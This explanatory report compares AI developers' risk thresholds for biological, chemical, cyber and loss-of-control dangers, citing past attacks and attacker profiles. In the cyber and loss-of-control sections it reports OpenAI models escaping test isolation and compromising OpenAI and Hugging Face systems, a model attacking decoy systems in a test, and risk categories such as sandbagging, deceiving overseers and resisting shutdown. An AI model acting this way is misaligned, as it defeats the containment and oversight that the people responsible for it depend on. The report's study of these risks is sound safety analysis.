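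Anthropic explains the terms in footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. The "small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The comparison to COVID-19 is now in a footnote too, where Anthropic specifies weapons that could cause events "with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

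Anthropic wrote in its log of policy updates that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days after the new version took effect, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold".

### Did Anthropic raise the bar or lower it?

Anthropic lowered the amount of harm that counts. COVID-19 caused more than 7 million confirmed deaths, so a weapon that could kill eight million people would hardly have been "far beyond" it under the old wording, but is certainly "comparable" under the new wording. Anthropic does not specify how to measure the pandemic's "consequences". The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and the term could also include economic damage.

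A model must now give more help to meet Anthropic's threshold. Suppose a model let one of the world's leading specialists work five times as fast. That would surely have counted as significant help under version 3.0, and version 2.1 listed faster processes as an example. It would not count under the current wording, because the team would still need the specialist.

Two critics concluded that Anthropic had made its threshold harder to reach. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model below the new threshold may still have reached the old one. This mattered for Opus 4.8 because Anthropic relied on an earlier risk assessment, reasoning that the new model did not go beyond Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. Yet Opus 4.8 had outscored Mythos Preview on two of the chemical and biological tests. Zvi Mowshowitz,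 in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and the change a weakening of the policy. He also objected to the assumption that scarce expertise is the only obstacle worth measuring.

The claim that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach goes too far, because a model that could replace the specialists for a weapon as bad as COVID-19, but no worse, would cross the new threshold and not the old one. But Anthropic's defence is also weak. In the system card, Anthropic argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. One would expect this if the new threshold were harder to reach. To show that it had only clarified the threshold, Anthropic would also have to show that a model below the new threshold is below the old one.

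Which change matters more depends on which condition keeps current models below the threshold. The best evidence is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5, a later and more capable model. Anthropic judged that it did not reach the upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the help described in version 3.0. Under the February wording, Anthropic would probably have had to argue that this help did not extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19. Under the current wording, it could argue that the model does not replace a world-leading specialist. So Anthropic appears to have made the threshold harder to reach where its models were getting close to it, which is more than a "clarification".

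The best argument for the new threshold is that it is also easier to test. Testers can now compare a model's advice with that of human experts, whereas the February wording required someone to estimate the toll of a weapon that nobody had built. For the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to grade the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median grade was 2, and no expert has yet placed any of the company's models at the highest level.

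Those grades are still opinions. Two of the chemists judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of Anthropic's decision depended on exercises of this kind, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model. Because of the footnote, somebody must still decide whether a weapon could do as much damage as COVID-19.

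Crossing the upper threshold now has fewer consequences than it did in 2025. Under version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic expected a model above that threshold to need ASL-4 safeguards, including protection against theft by states, though it had not yet worked out the details. Under version 3.4, it plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to the weapons the threshold covers, and propose policies for detecting them early. It now only recommends, for the industry as a whole, security that could withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic has already put part of its own plan into effect by restricting access to some biological research capabilities in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it placed both below the threshold.

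### OpenAI and the CDC's list

OpenAI's upper level, Critical, applies to a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent". The CDC uses the term "Category A". It drew up its list of Category A agents around 2000 to help American health authorities prepare for bioterrorism.

The CDC's list has three categories. Category A has the highest priority and contains anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox, tularemia and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. The CDC chose them because they spread easily or are easy for an attacker to spread, could kill many people, might cause panic, and require special preparation by health authorities. Category B contains agents that are somewhat harder to spread and kill fewer people, and Category C contains emerging diseases that someone might turn into weapons in future.

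OpenAI must mean a novel agent that would meet the criteria for Category A, since the category itself lists only known agents. This standard is loose because the diseases in Category A differ greatly. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Anthrax almost never passes from one person to another, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. OpenAI describes the category in terms of high mortality and easy transmission, which fits smallpox much better than anthrax or botulism. Two of the CDC's criteria also depend on how the public and the authorities would respond. A new disease would almost automatically meet one of them, the need for special preparations, because nobody would have stockpiled a vaccine.

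The choice of anchor can affect whether a threshold covers a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. That virus is not in Category A, and in the first year of the pandemic it killed perhaps 1% or less of the people it infected, whereas smallpox killed about 30%. A new virus like it would meet Anthropic's condition on consequences but might not match Category A agents on mortality. OpenAI would probably still count it, because OpenAI gives Category A only as an example and describes the risk at this level as millions of deaths.

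A comparison with Category A is easier to apply in advance than one with COVID-19, because experts can judge an agent's properties before anyone releases it. The toll of COVID-19 depended on lockdowns, hospitals and the speed of vaccine development as well as on the virus. But the toll is what people want to prevent, and a comparison with Category A gives little information about it.

A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of making "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. "Regulated" covers existing agents, so a model that can make a known weapon this way meets the threshold.

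### Known or novel, beginner or expert

In the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, Microsoft combines the attacker's skill with the novelty of the weapon and refers to no past event. A model reaches Medium if it gives an expert some assistance with a known CBRN weapon. It reaches High if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel weapon, or to someone with a scientific or technical education working on a known one. Critical covers an expert working on a "highly dangerous novel threat" and a low-skilled person working on a known weapon. OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background and so resembles Microsoft's person with a scientific or technical education, and both companies place this person at High.

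Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 also graded weapons by their impact. It distinguished known weapons of medium impact in the hands of people with low or moderate skills; high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, in the hands of skilled people; and high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities. This avoids a weakness of dividing weapons only into known and novel ones, since a known agent such as smallpox could do more harm than a new one.

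Google DeepMind changed its wording during 2025. Version 2.0 of its framework described a model that could significantly assist a "low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. In version 3.0, the company replaced mass casualties with the less concrete terms "reference scenarios" and "severe scale", and it did not name the scenarios.

The table below uses the May 2025 wording for Microsoft and Amazon. For xAI, it uses the version that METR quoted.

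| Framework | Anchor | Known or novel weapon | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower threshold, version 3.4 | People with basic technical backgrounds; "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Known | ASL-3 protections: filters on dangerous requests, access controls, security against theft |
| Anthropic, upper threshold, version 3.4 | World-leading specialists; COVID-19 in a footnote | Novel | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
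| OpenAI, High, version 2 | Known threats; the tools of 2021 | Known | Security controls, and safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical, version 2 | CDC Category A, or full automation | Novel; also regulated agents if fully automated | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Reference scenarios"; "severe scale" | Not specified | Internal approval of a safety case before general release |
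| Meta, 2025 | Known agents, graded by impact | Both | No release at high risk; a halt to development at critical risk |
| Microsoft, 2025 | The attacker's level of education | Both | Further review and safeguards before release, at High and Critical |
| Amazon, 2025 | Publicly available research and tools | Not specified | No release without safeguards |
| xAI, 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | Not specified | No release until the model is below the limit |

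### Why nuclear and radiological weapons get so little attention

Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft mention biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, but they use one threshold, or one set of levels, for all four, so the same wording has to cover a new pathogen and a bomb that scatters radioactive material. OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, and puts nuclear and radiological ones in a category it is still researching. Anthropic covered all four until February 2026, then kept only two. It gives no reason in its policy or changelog.

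Anthropic's criteria for choosing its priorities suggest some possible reasons. The company looks for threats that are both highly likely and potentially very damaging, and in which AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies. It gives lower priority to attacks that "have been relatively rare or less damaging historically", unless AI is likely to change that pattern.

No radiological attack has killed large numbers of people, and no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon. The main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is the material, which governments guard and no chatbot can supply. For biological weapons, Anthropic regards expertise as the main barrier, and a model might well provide that. Biological attacks have also been rare and have killed few people, so the historical record alone cannot explain why biology is treated differently. A contagious agent, however, could do far more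 damage than any past attack, and a model could plausibly help somebody make one.

The difficulty of testing is probably another reason. Governments classify much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons, so a company needs official help to write realistic questions and check the answers. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration for this purpose.

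The laws of California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice still cover all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic therefore remains responsible for nuclear and radiological risks under California's law, which sets a much lower threshold of harm. It handles its obligations under the Californian and European rules in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

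## What do the cyber and autonomy thresholds refer to?

The cyber thresholds from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly describe how well defended a target is and how little human help a model needs to break into it. None of them refers to a past attack, although there are well-known ones. No past disaster involved an AI escaping human control, so for their autonomy thresholds the companies compare a model with human researchers, or the speed of AI progress with that of earlier years.

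### Hardened targets

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (those with defences beyond the standard ones), or if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Either ability would remove a bottleneck, since skilled attackers are scarce. OpenAI expects models at this level to increase existing harm by "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks" and perhaps upsetting the balance between attack and defence. The reference point is therefore the present state of computer crime, but OpenAI gives no figure for it, so nobody can tell how large an increase would count.

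The Critical level also has two routes. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) and build exploits (working ways of using those flaws) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems." It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI reserves this level for threats without a ready precedent, so it could hardly have used a past attack as the measure. It does describe a possible catastrophe, in which somebody acting alone hacks military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

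"Severity" here means the grade security engineers assign to a flaw, based largely on how much control it gives an attacker over the affected system. A flaw in a program that hardly anybody uses can get the top grade.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to harm without specifying an amount. In version 3.0 of its framework, a model reaches the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at "severe scale", the same phrase as in its weapons threshold. Version 2.0 more concretely required the model to cut an attacker's overall costs by a factor of ten or more, which a tester could at least try to measure. Under version 3.0, somebody must first decide which attacks are high-impact and how much harm is severe.

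Meta's 2025 framework starts from outcomes the company wants to prevent. Two of them resemble OpenAI's two levels: a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network entirely on its own, or it finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them. Another is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. This is the only cyber outcome in the framework that mentions damage, and Meta doesn't specify a sum for "widespread".

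Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, but in April 2026 the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell in advance what ability would lead Anthropic to withhold another model.

### Where NotPetya and WannaCry would fit

The thresholds described above don't refer to WannaCry or NotPetya, the two destructive programs from 2017 that are the obvious candidates for a cyber equivalent of COVID-19. WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May and disrupted hospitals across England. NotPetya followed in June.

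OpenAI comes closest to them in a supporting document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophes that the company's cyber safeguards should prevent:

- somebody develops a "wormable" exploit, one that can spread by itself, against a widely used system;
- an attack disrupts industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure;
- a major intrusion into international financial systems has "multibillion-dollar consequences".

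Each scenario has a real predecessor that OpenAI does not name. WannaCry and NotPetya spread by themselves through Windows computers. Hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015. In 2016, thieves tried to take almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. The scenarios read like larger versions of these events and may well have been based on them.

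Losses on the scale of the 2017 cyberattacks would fall far short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it. NotPetya did perhaps a twentieth of the economic damage required, and the risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated that WannaCry's damage could reach $4 billion, or a fiftieth. OpenAI's own financial scenario could also fall short, because "multibillion-dollar consequences" could mean $5 billion. That would exceed the $1 billion threshold in the company's Frontier Governance Framework but fall far below the figure in the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI assessed Astra. Either the scenario describes only the minimum loss, or OpenAI in practice worries about smaller losses than its definition suggests.

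Because OpenAI requires a harm to be "net new", past attacks help show which harms to exclude as well as which to include. Russian military hackers released NotPetya in 2017 using the tools of the time, so a state that repeated the attack with a model's help would not be causing a net new harm. A small criminal group that did the same would be, because OpenAI's criterion considers who can cause the harm and at what cost.

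NotPetya would also have been a poor reference point for the Critical level. Both NotPetya and WannaCry exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March 2017, so the attackers did not need a zero-day. The programs did so much damage partly because many organisations had not installed the update. A threshold based on these attacks would have measured how much damage a model can do to organisations with ordinary, out-of-date defences. OpenAI's High level is closer to that than its Critical level is.

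### Astra from August to September 2026

OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that several of the company's models escaped their isolation that summer during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but its test results arrived within weeks.

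After a few days of evaluations, OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra was that it could not rule out the Critical level. It reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

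On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large paused run under new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

When OpenAI released Astra, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

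Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. In September, it declared in the same post that the level had been reached and that its safeguards were sufficient, so the duty to halt never clearly applied. OpenAI did slow down, and it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But it decided case by case what to pause and for how long, and some training of Astra continued under stricter controls.

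By then OpenAI had also decided to change the framework, and wanted a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The first model to reach a Critical threshold therefore did so under a text that OpenAI already considered inadequate. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for its new practices, which would include structured safety documentation before a frontier training run could continue.

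### What settled the question

OpenAI relied on automated tests, trials supervised by its own experts, and an outside assessment. Astra's most impressive automated result was 100% on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But this was the least informative of the automated tests, because OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

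OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far less output. During the test, it also found two flaws that the software's maintainers had not known about.

The most direct evidence came from the supervised trials, in which Astra had to attack widely used, hardened software without human ideas or guidance. The experts could intervene only for safety and to check the results. Astra succeeded in the browser trial after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the real product's protections. It needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. In the other trial, it started with an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

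The security company Irregular tested both models independently. Its results, and two of OpenAI's own, show how much had changed between them:

| Test | What counts as success | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, run by OpenAI | Working out how a program functions without its source code, within four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench, run by OpenAI | Breaking into software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
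| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Attacking real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Completing a long attack scenario at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular's findings also give the best reason to doubt the designation. Astra broke into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard FrontierCyber challenges remained unsolved. Astra solved none of the seven in the top category, "Elite". The Critical threshold calls for exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but OpenAI's supervised trials covered one browser and one operating system.

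These results need not contradict each other. OpenAI's framework does not define "hardened", and the official release of a major browser is hardened by most people's standards, even if Irregular's hardest targets have stronger protection. OpenAI also treats every test result as a lower bound, since more time or better tools might reveal more ability. Still, two successes are not "many", and OpenAI seems to have extrapolated from them and from the steep improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. That is reasonable for a precaution but goes further than the published evidence. OpenAI also uses milder language in its public summary than in the threshold, replacing "hardened" critical systems with "well-protected systems" and saying that Astra can break into them "with the right tools and access".

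Loose wording had a different effect here than Williams and Freund's account of incentives would suggest. OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell short of Critical, but it declared the threshold reached. That decision may have been easier because the safeguards were ready by then.

### No test measured the damage

The model succeeds in these tests by producing a working exploit, completing an attack scenario, or retrieving a secret code that it could have read only by breaking in. The tests don't measure how many computers an attack would reach, how long the victims would take to recover, or what it would cost them. In Irregular's tests, Astra exploited a flaw that would let anyone read and change data in a widely used cloud database without a password. Such a flaw could clearly be expensive, but the system card doesn't estimate the cost.

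OpenAI's reasoning accounts for the scale of harm only through the three catastrophe scenarios. For each scenario, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. Researchers have built quantitative models that estimate expected losses from test results, but OpenAI's published reasons for the designation do not include one.

The designation is therefore a judgement about Astra's hacking skill. It would have been the same whether the systems Astra can break into all belonged to companies with good backups or to hospitals with none. NotPetya cost as much as it did partly because its victims had lost the data they needed to recover, and no test of a model's hacking ability can measure how well victims would recover.

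### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. No such event has caused a disaster, so a company cannot define this danger as "comparable to" a past disaster.

The Hugging Face incident is the nearest thing to a precedent, and OpenAI used it to design a test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its models had been working on, placed decoy systems around them, and counted how often a model attacked the decoys instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. The test shows whether a model would repeat a known failure in similar conditions, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of failure, which are the main worry.

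The Preparedness Framework has no threshold specifically for loss of control. OpenAI places most of the relevant abilities in "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track with High and Critical levels. One is autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. Another is sandbagging, or performing worse in a safety test than in real use. A third is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers. OpenAI considered its threat models for autonomy too immature for tracking. Only its newer Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for loss of control.

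Google DeepMind defines its levels by what its staff can rule out. A model reaches the first level when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further precautions, the company can no longer rule out the model undermining human control. This is a sensible way to define a danger that nobody has seen, but it makes the threshold depend on how good the company's tests are. In principle, the models of a developer with weak tests should reach the level sooner, because the developer can rule out less.

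OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, proposes a broader comparison, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". A threshold based on this would have to specify which people and which tasks, and whether the people may use AI.

### Comparison with human researchers

The thresholds closest to loss of control concern AI that does AI research. OpenAI explains in its framework that if research speeds up a great deal, new abilities and risks could appear faster than people can find and deal with them, and people might lose control of the system.

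A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers achieved in 2024. One way for a model to reach the Critical level is to be a superhuman research scientist. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy set its first threshold lower, at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

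A threshold based on what a mid-career engineer contributes is easier to picture than a catastrophe that has never happened, because people inside an AI company know roughly what such an engineer does. But models have uneven abilities. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real problems from its research experiments, most of them bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 (about 78%). Many teams would gladly hire an engineer with that record, but the score was below the level OpenAI uses as an indicator of High capability. OpenAI also placed Astra below High in self-improvement overall.

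The 2024 baseline also becomes harder to use over time. By late 2026, few researchers can remember in detail how long a task took two years earlier, and newer employees were not at OpenAI then. The company would have to estimate the gain from old records or ask some researchers to work without the tools they now depend on.

### Two years of AI progress in one

The other stand-in is the speed of AI progress. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level by producing a "generational" improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must last for several months.

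Anthropic's comparison describes a model that fits two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic has kept it through several revisions since version 3.0, and it is still in the July 2026 version. In a footnote's example, a normal year multiplies progress by 9, so a year at the threshold multiplies it by 81.

An increase from 9 to 81 in a year's growth factor is only a doubling of pace, because progress compounds. If a normal year multiplies some measure of AI by *g*, two normal years multiply it by *g*², which is 81 when *g* is 9. A year at double the pace produces the same growth. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, a full year would multiply the measure by 9⁵, or about 59,000. On speed alone, Anthropic's threshold is therefore much easier to reach, although OpenAI's requires the acceleration to last only for months.

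The result depends heavily on the estimate of a normal year. In version 2.1, Anthropic estimated that "effective compute", the computing power used for training after adjusting for better methods, had grown by a factor of about 35 a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years of that growth in one year would be a factor of 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The 35 and the 9 may not measure the same thing, but they show how much two descriptions of the past can differ even when both are used to define a doubling of speed.

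Anthropic found this threshold hard to define, and choosing a measure is only part of the difficulty. Progress also depends on money and chips. If a company doubles its computing power and improves its models faster as a result, that gain should not count toward the threshold, but nobody has a reliable way to separate it from the gain due to the model's work. Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. An engineer who writes code three times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

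A company also can't fully measure a year's progress until the year is over, and by then the safeguards should long have been in place. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling its measure of pace a "lagging indicator" and pairing it with what it calls a leading one, the superhuman research scientist. A company that wants to act early must therefore forecast the acceleration from tests like the one with the 41 research problems.

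Even a perfect measurement of pace would not show what pace is dangerous. Both companies treat the pace of earlier years as one that people could keep up with. That is plausible, since no loss of control over an AI system led to disaster in those years, but the systems of 2018 to 2024 were also much weaker and easier to supervise. OpenAI's framework does not explain why oversight should fail at five times the pace of 2024 but not at three times.

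## Which attacker do the thresholds have in mind?

Nearly all capability thresholds, apart from those for AI research and loss of control, assume an attacker who uses the model to do harm. The choice of attacker can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A model that would teach a biology graduate a great deal might teach a national weapons laboratory nothing, so it could cross a threshold for graduates but not one for states.

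### From the novice to the state

The attackers that the companies describe range from one person with some technical education to the best hackers of the most powerful countries. Few of the profiles are complete. The table includes two from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) because they are among the most detailed, although Anthropic has since replaced that version.

| Assumed attacker | Skills | Money and time | Where the profile appears |
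|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A basic relevant technical background | Not stated | OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry |
| Individual or group with a basic technical background | For example, an undergraduate science degree | Some funding; up to a year | Anthropic, lower weapons threshold, version 2.2 |
| Small organisation | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI, second cyber tier, Frontier Governance Framework |
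| Expert | Not defined | Not stated | OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry |
| Well-resourced team | Support from recent PhDs of leading programmes | Millions of dollars; time not stated | Anthropic, upper weapons threshold, version 3.4 |
| Moderately resourced state programme | Entry-level PhD biologists | Not stated | Anthropic, upper weapons threshold, version 2.2 |
| Users with the backing of a top-tier state, and company insiders | Up to the company's most privileged engineers and its chief executive | Not stated | Anthropic, automated research, version 3.4 |

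The missing deadlines matter because a novice with ten years could earn a doctorate. Without a time limit, "novice" describes only the attacker's skill at the start.

The "state" in Anthropic's state programme threshold also referred partly to the level attackers would reach with the model's help. In an appendix to version 2.2, Anthropic defined the threshold as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. The current profile describes much the same people without calling them a state. Anthropic says it wants to cover teams that real attackers could realistically have.

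OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds with little detail about attackers. The High level in the Preparedness Framework doesn't mention one. OpenAI repeated that wording in its Frontier Governance Framework and added that the model gives substantial uplift "to small organizations", but didn't specify their skills or budget. A model can reach the Critical level, which OpenAI applied to Astra, in two ways. In one of them, the model needs only a general goal from a person. Almost anyone can supply that, so the Critical level doesn't need to specify an attacker's skills or budget.

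### Why the thief differs from the user

A second kind of attacker steals the model's weights instead of using the company's product. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. The usual scale for this danger comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attack that a company at that level could probably stop.

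| Security level | Attacks it should stop | Approximate effort behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
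| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's profiles specify the attacker's people, time and money, which most of the misuse profiles leave out. But they cover only the ability to break in. Stealing a biology model and using it take different skills, and a criminal gang or a biology graduate may have only one of them.

That is one reason a single policy can assume two different attackers. In version 2.2, Anthropic worried about misuse by people with an undergraduate degree, but wanted its ASL-3 security to stop organised cybercriminals, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most of its own employees. It left out state hackers who specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources, because further testing should show that the model would not make these groups much more dangerous. A state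 with its own weapons scientists has little to gain from a model that helps beginners.

The argument holds only if the thief keeps the model. A state could also pass the weights to a militant group, publish them, or lose them to another thief, and then novices would have the model. Anthropic partly answered this objection when it excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025. It explains in its changelog that the lower weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the safeguards on nearly any request) than from theft. The relative likelihood could change if jailbreaks became harder and theft did not.

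For more dangerous models, the two profiles become more similar. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic now calls for roughly SL4 security once a model can replace world-leading weapons specialists or automate AI research. The level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system of shared safety rules. Parties inside such a system would not need to treat each other as potential thieves, so the required security depends on international politics as well as on the model.

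### Aum Shinrikyo

The attackers in the table are assumptions, and there are only a few real ones to compare them with. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the Tokyo sarin attack, comes closest to Anthropic's well-resourced team. It had tens of thousands of followers in Japan and Russia, and a network of businesses. Published estimates put its wealth as high as $1 billion, and its spending on chemical weapons is commonly estimated at about $30 million. Its chief chemist had a master's degree, and its chief biologist had done graduate work in virology. Their training was slightly below that of the PhDs in Anthropic's footnote, but the sect had more than enough money.

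Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned Aum members for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that the sect's biological programme failed. Aum attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, none of which is known to have killed anyone. Its chemical programme did produce a working weapon, sarin, which the sect used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994, nine months before the Tokyo attack. Danzig and colleagues judged the chemical programme more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested, because the sect had prepared that attack in a hurry.

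The same group, with the same leader and funding, therefore succeeded with chemical weapons and failed with biological ones. This supports the companies' view that biology was harder and that money alone did not make up for missing expertise. It also casts doubt on thresholds that use the same attacker for both kinds of weapon, as OpenAI's High level does, because a novice may be much closer to success with one than with the other.

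Danzig and colleagues blamed Aum's hierarchy as well as its lack of expertise. The hierarchy funded the weapons programmes quickly but distorted how members developed and assessed them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who compared Aum with several state programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), also stressed management and the practical knowledge that people acquire by working together. If organisation was the main obstacle, an AI model that replaced the missing specialist would not have been enough, though it might have helped by reducing the number of people who had to cooperate.

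### The anthrax letters

In 2010 the FBI closed its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a US National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI's conclusion therefore depends partly on circumstantial evidence and remains disputed.

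If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of expertise and the use of a government laboratory, but spent almost nothing. He fits none of the profiles in the table well. A model could have taught him little about an agent he had studied for most of his career, and OpenAI's threshold covers experts only when they are developing something new. The closest match is Microsoft's Medium level, which includes some assistance to an expert with a known weapon.

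The case is more relevant to safeguards than to thresholds. Under its current policy, Anthropic can exempt trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests. A respected scientist at a government biodefence laboratory is the sort of person who would qualify, and Ivins had passed his employer's checks. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic planned to vet and monitor these users and keep records of what they did, which would at least give investigators evidence to examine.

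### States and small groups

States have had the largest biological weapons programmes. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but its best-known deaths came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Japan used biological weapons in China before and during the Second World War, and estimates of the deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

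Iraq and South Africa are better matches for a "moderately resourced" state. Iraq had produced biological weapons by 1991 but apparently never used them, although its chemical attacks in the 1980s killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds. South Africa's apartheid-era programme mostly supplied poisons for assassinations. In these cases, the weapons a state could make are a poor guide to how many people it killed, because deaths also depended on whether its government chose to use them.

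The closest past case to the novice attacker in OpenAI's framework is probably the Rajneesh movement, a religious commune in Oregon. In 1984 a small group of its members, including a nurse who ran its medical services, contaminated food in local restaurants. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

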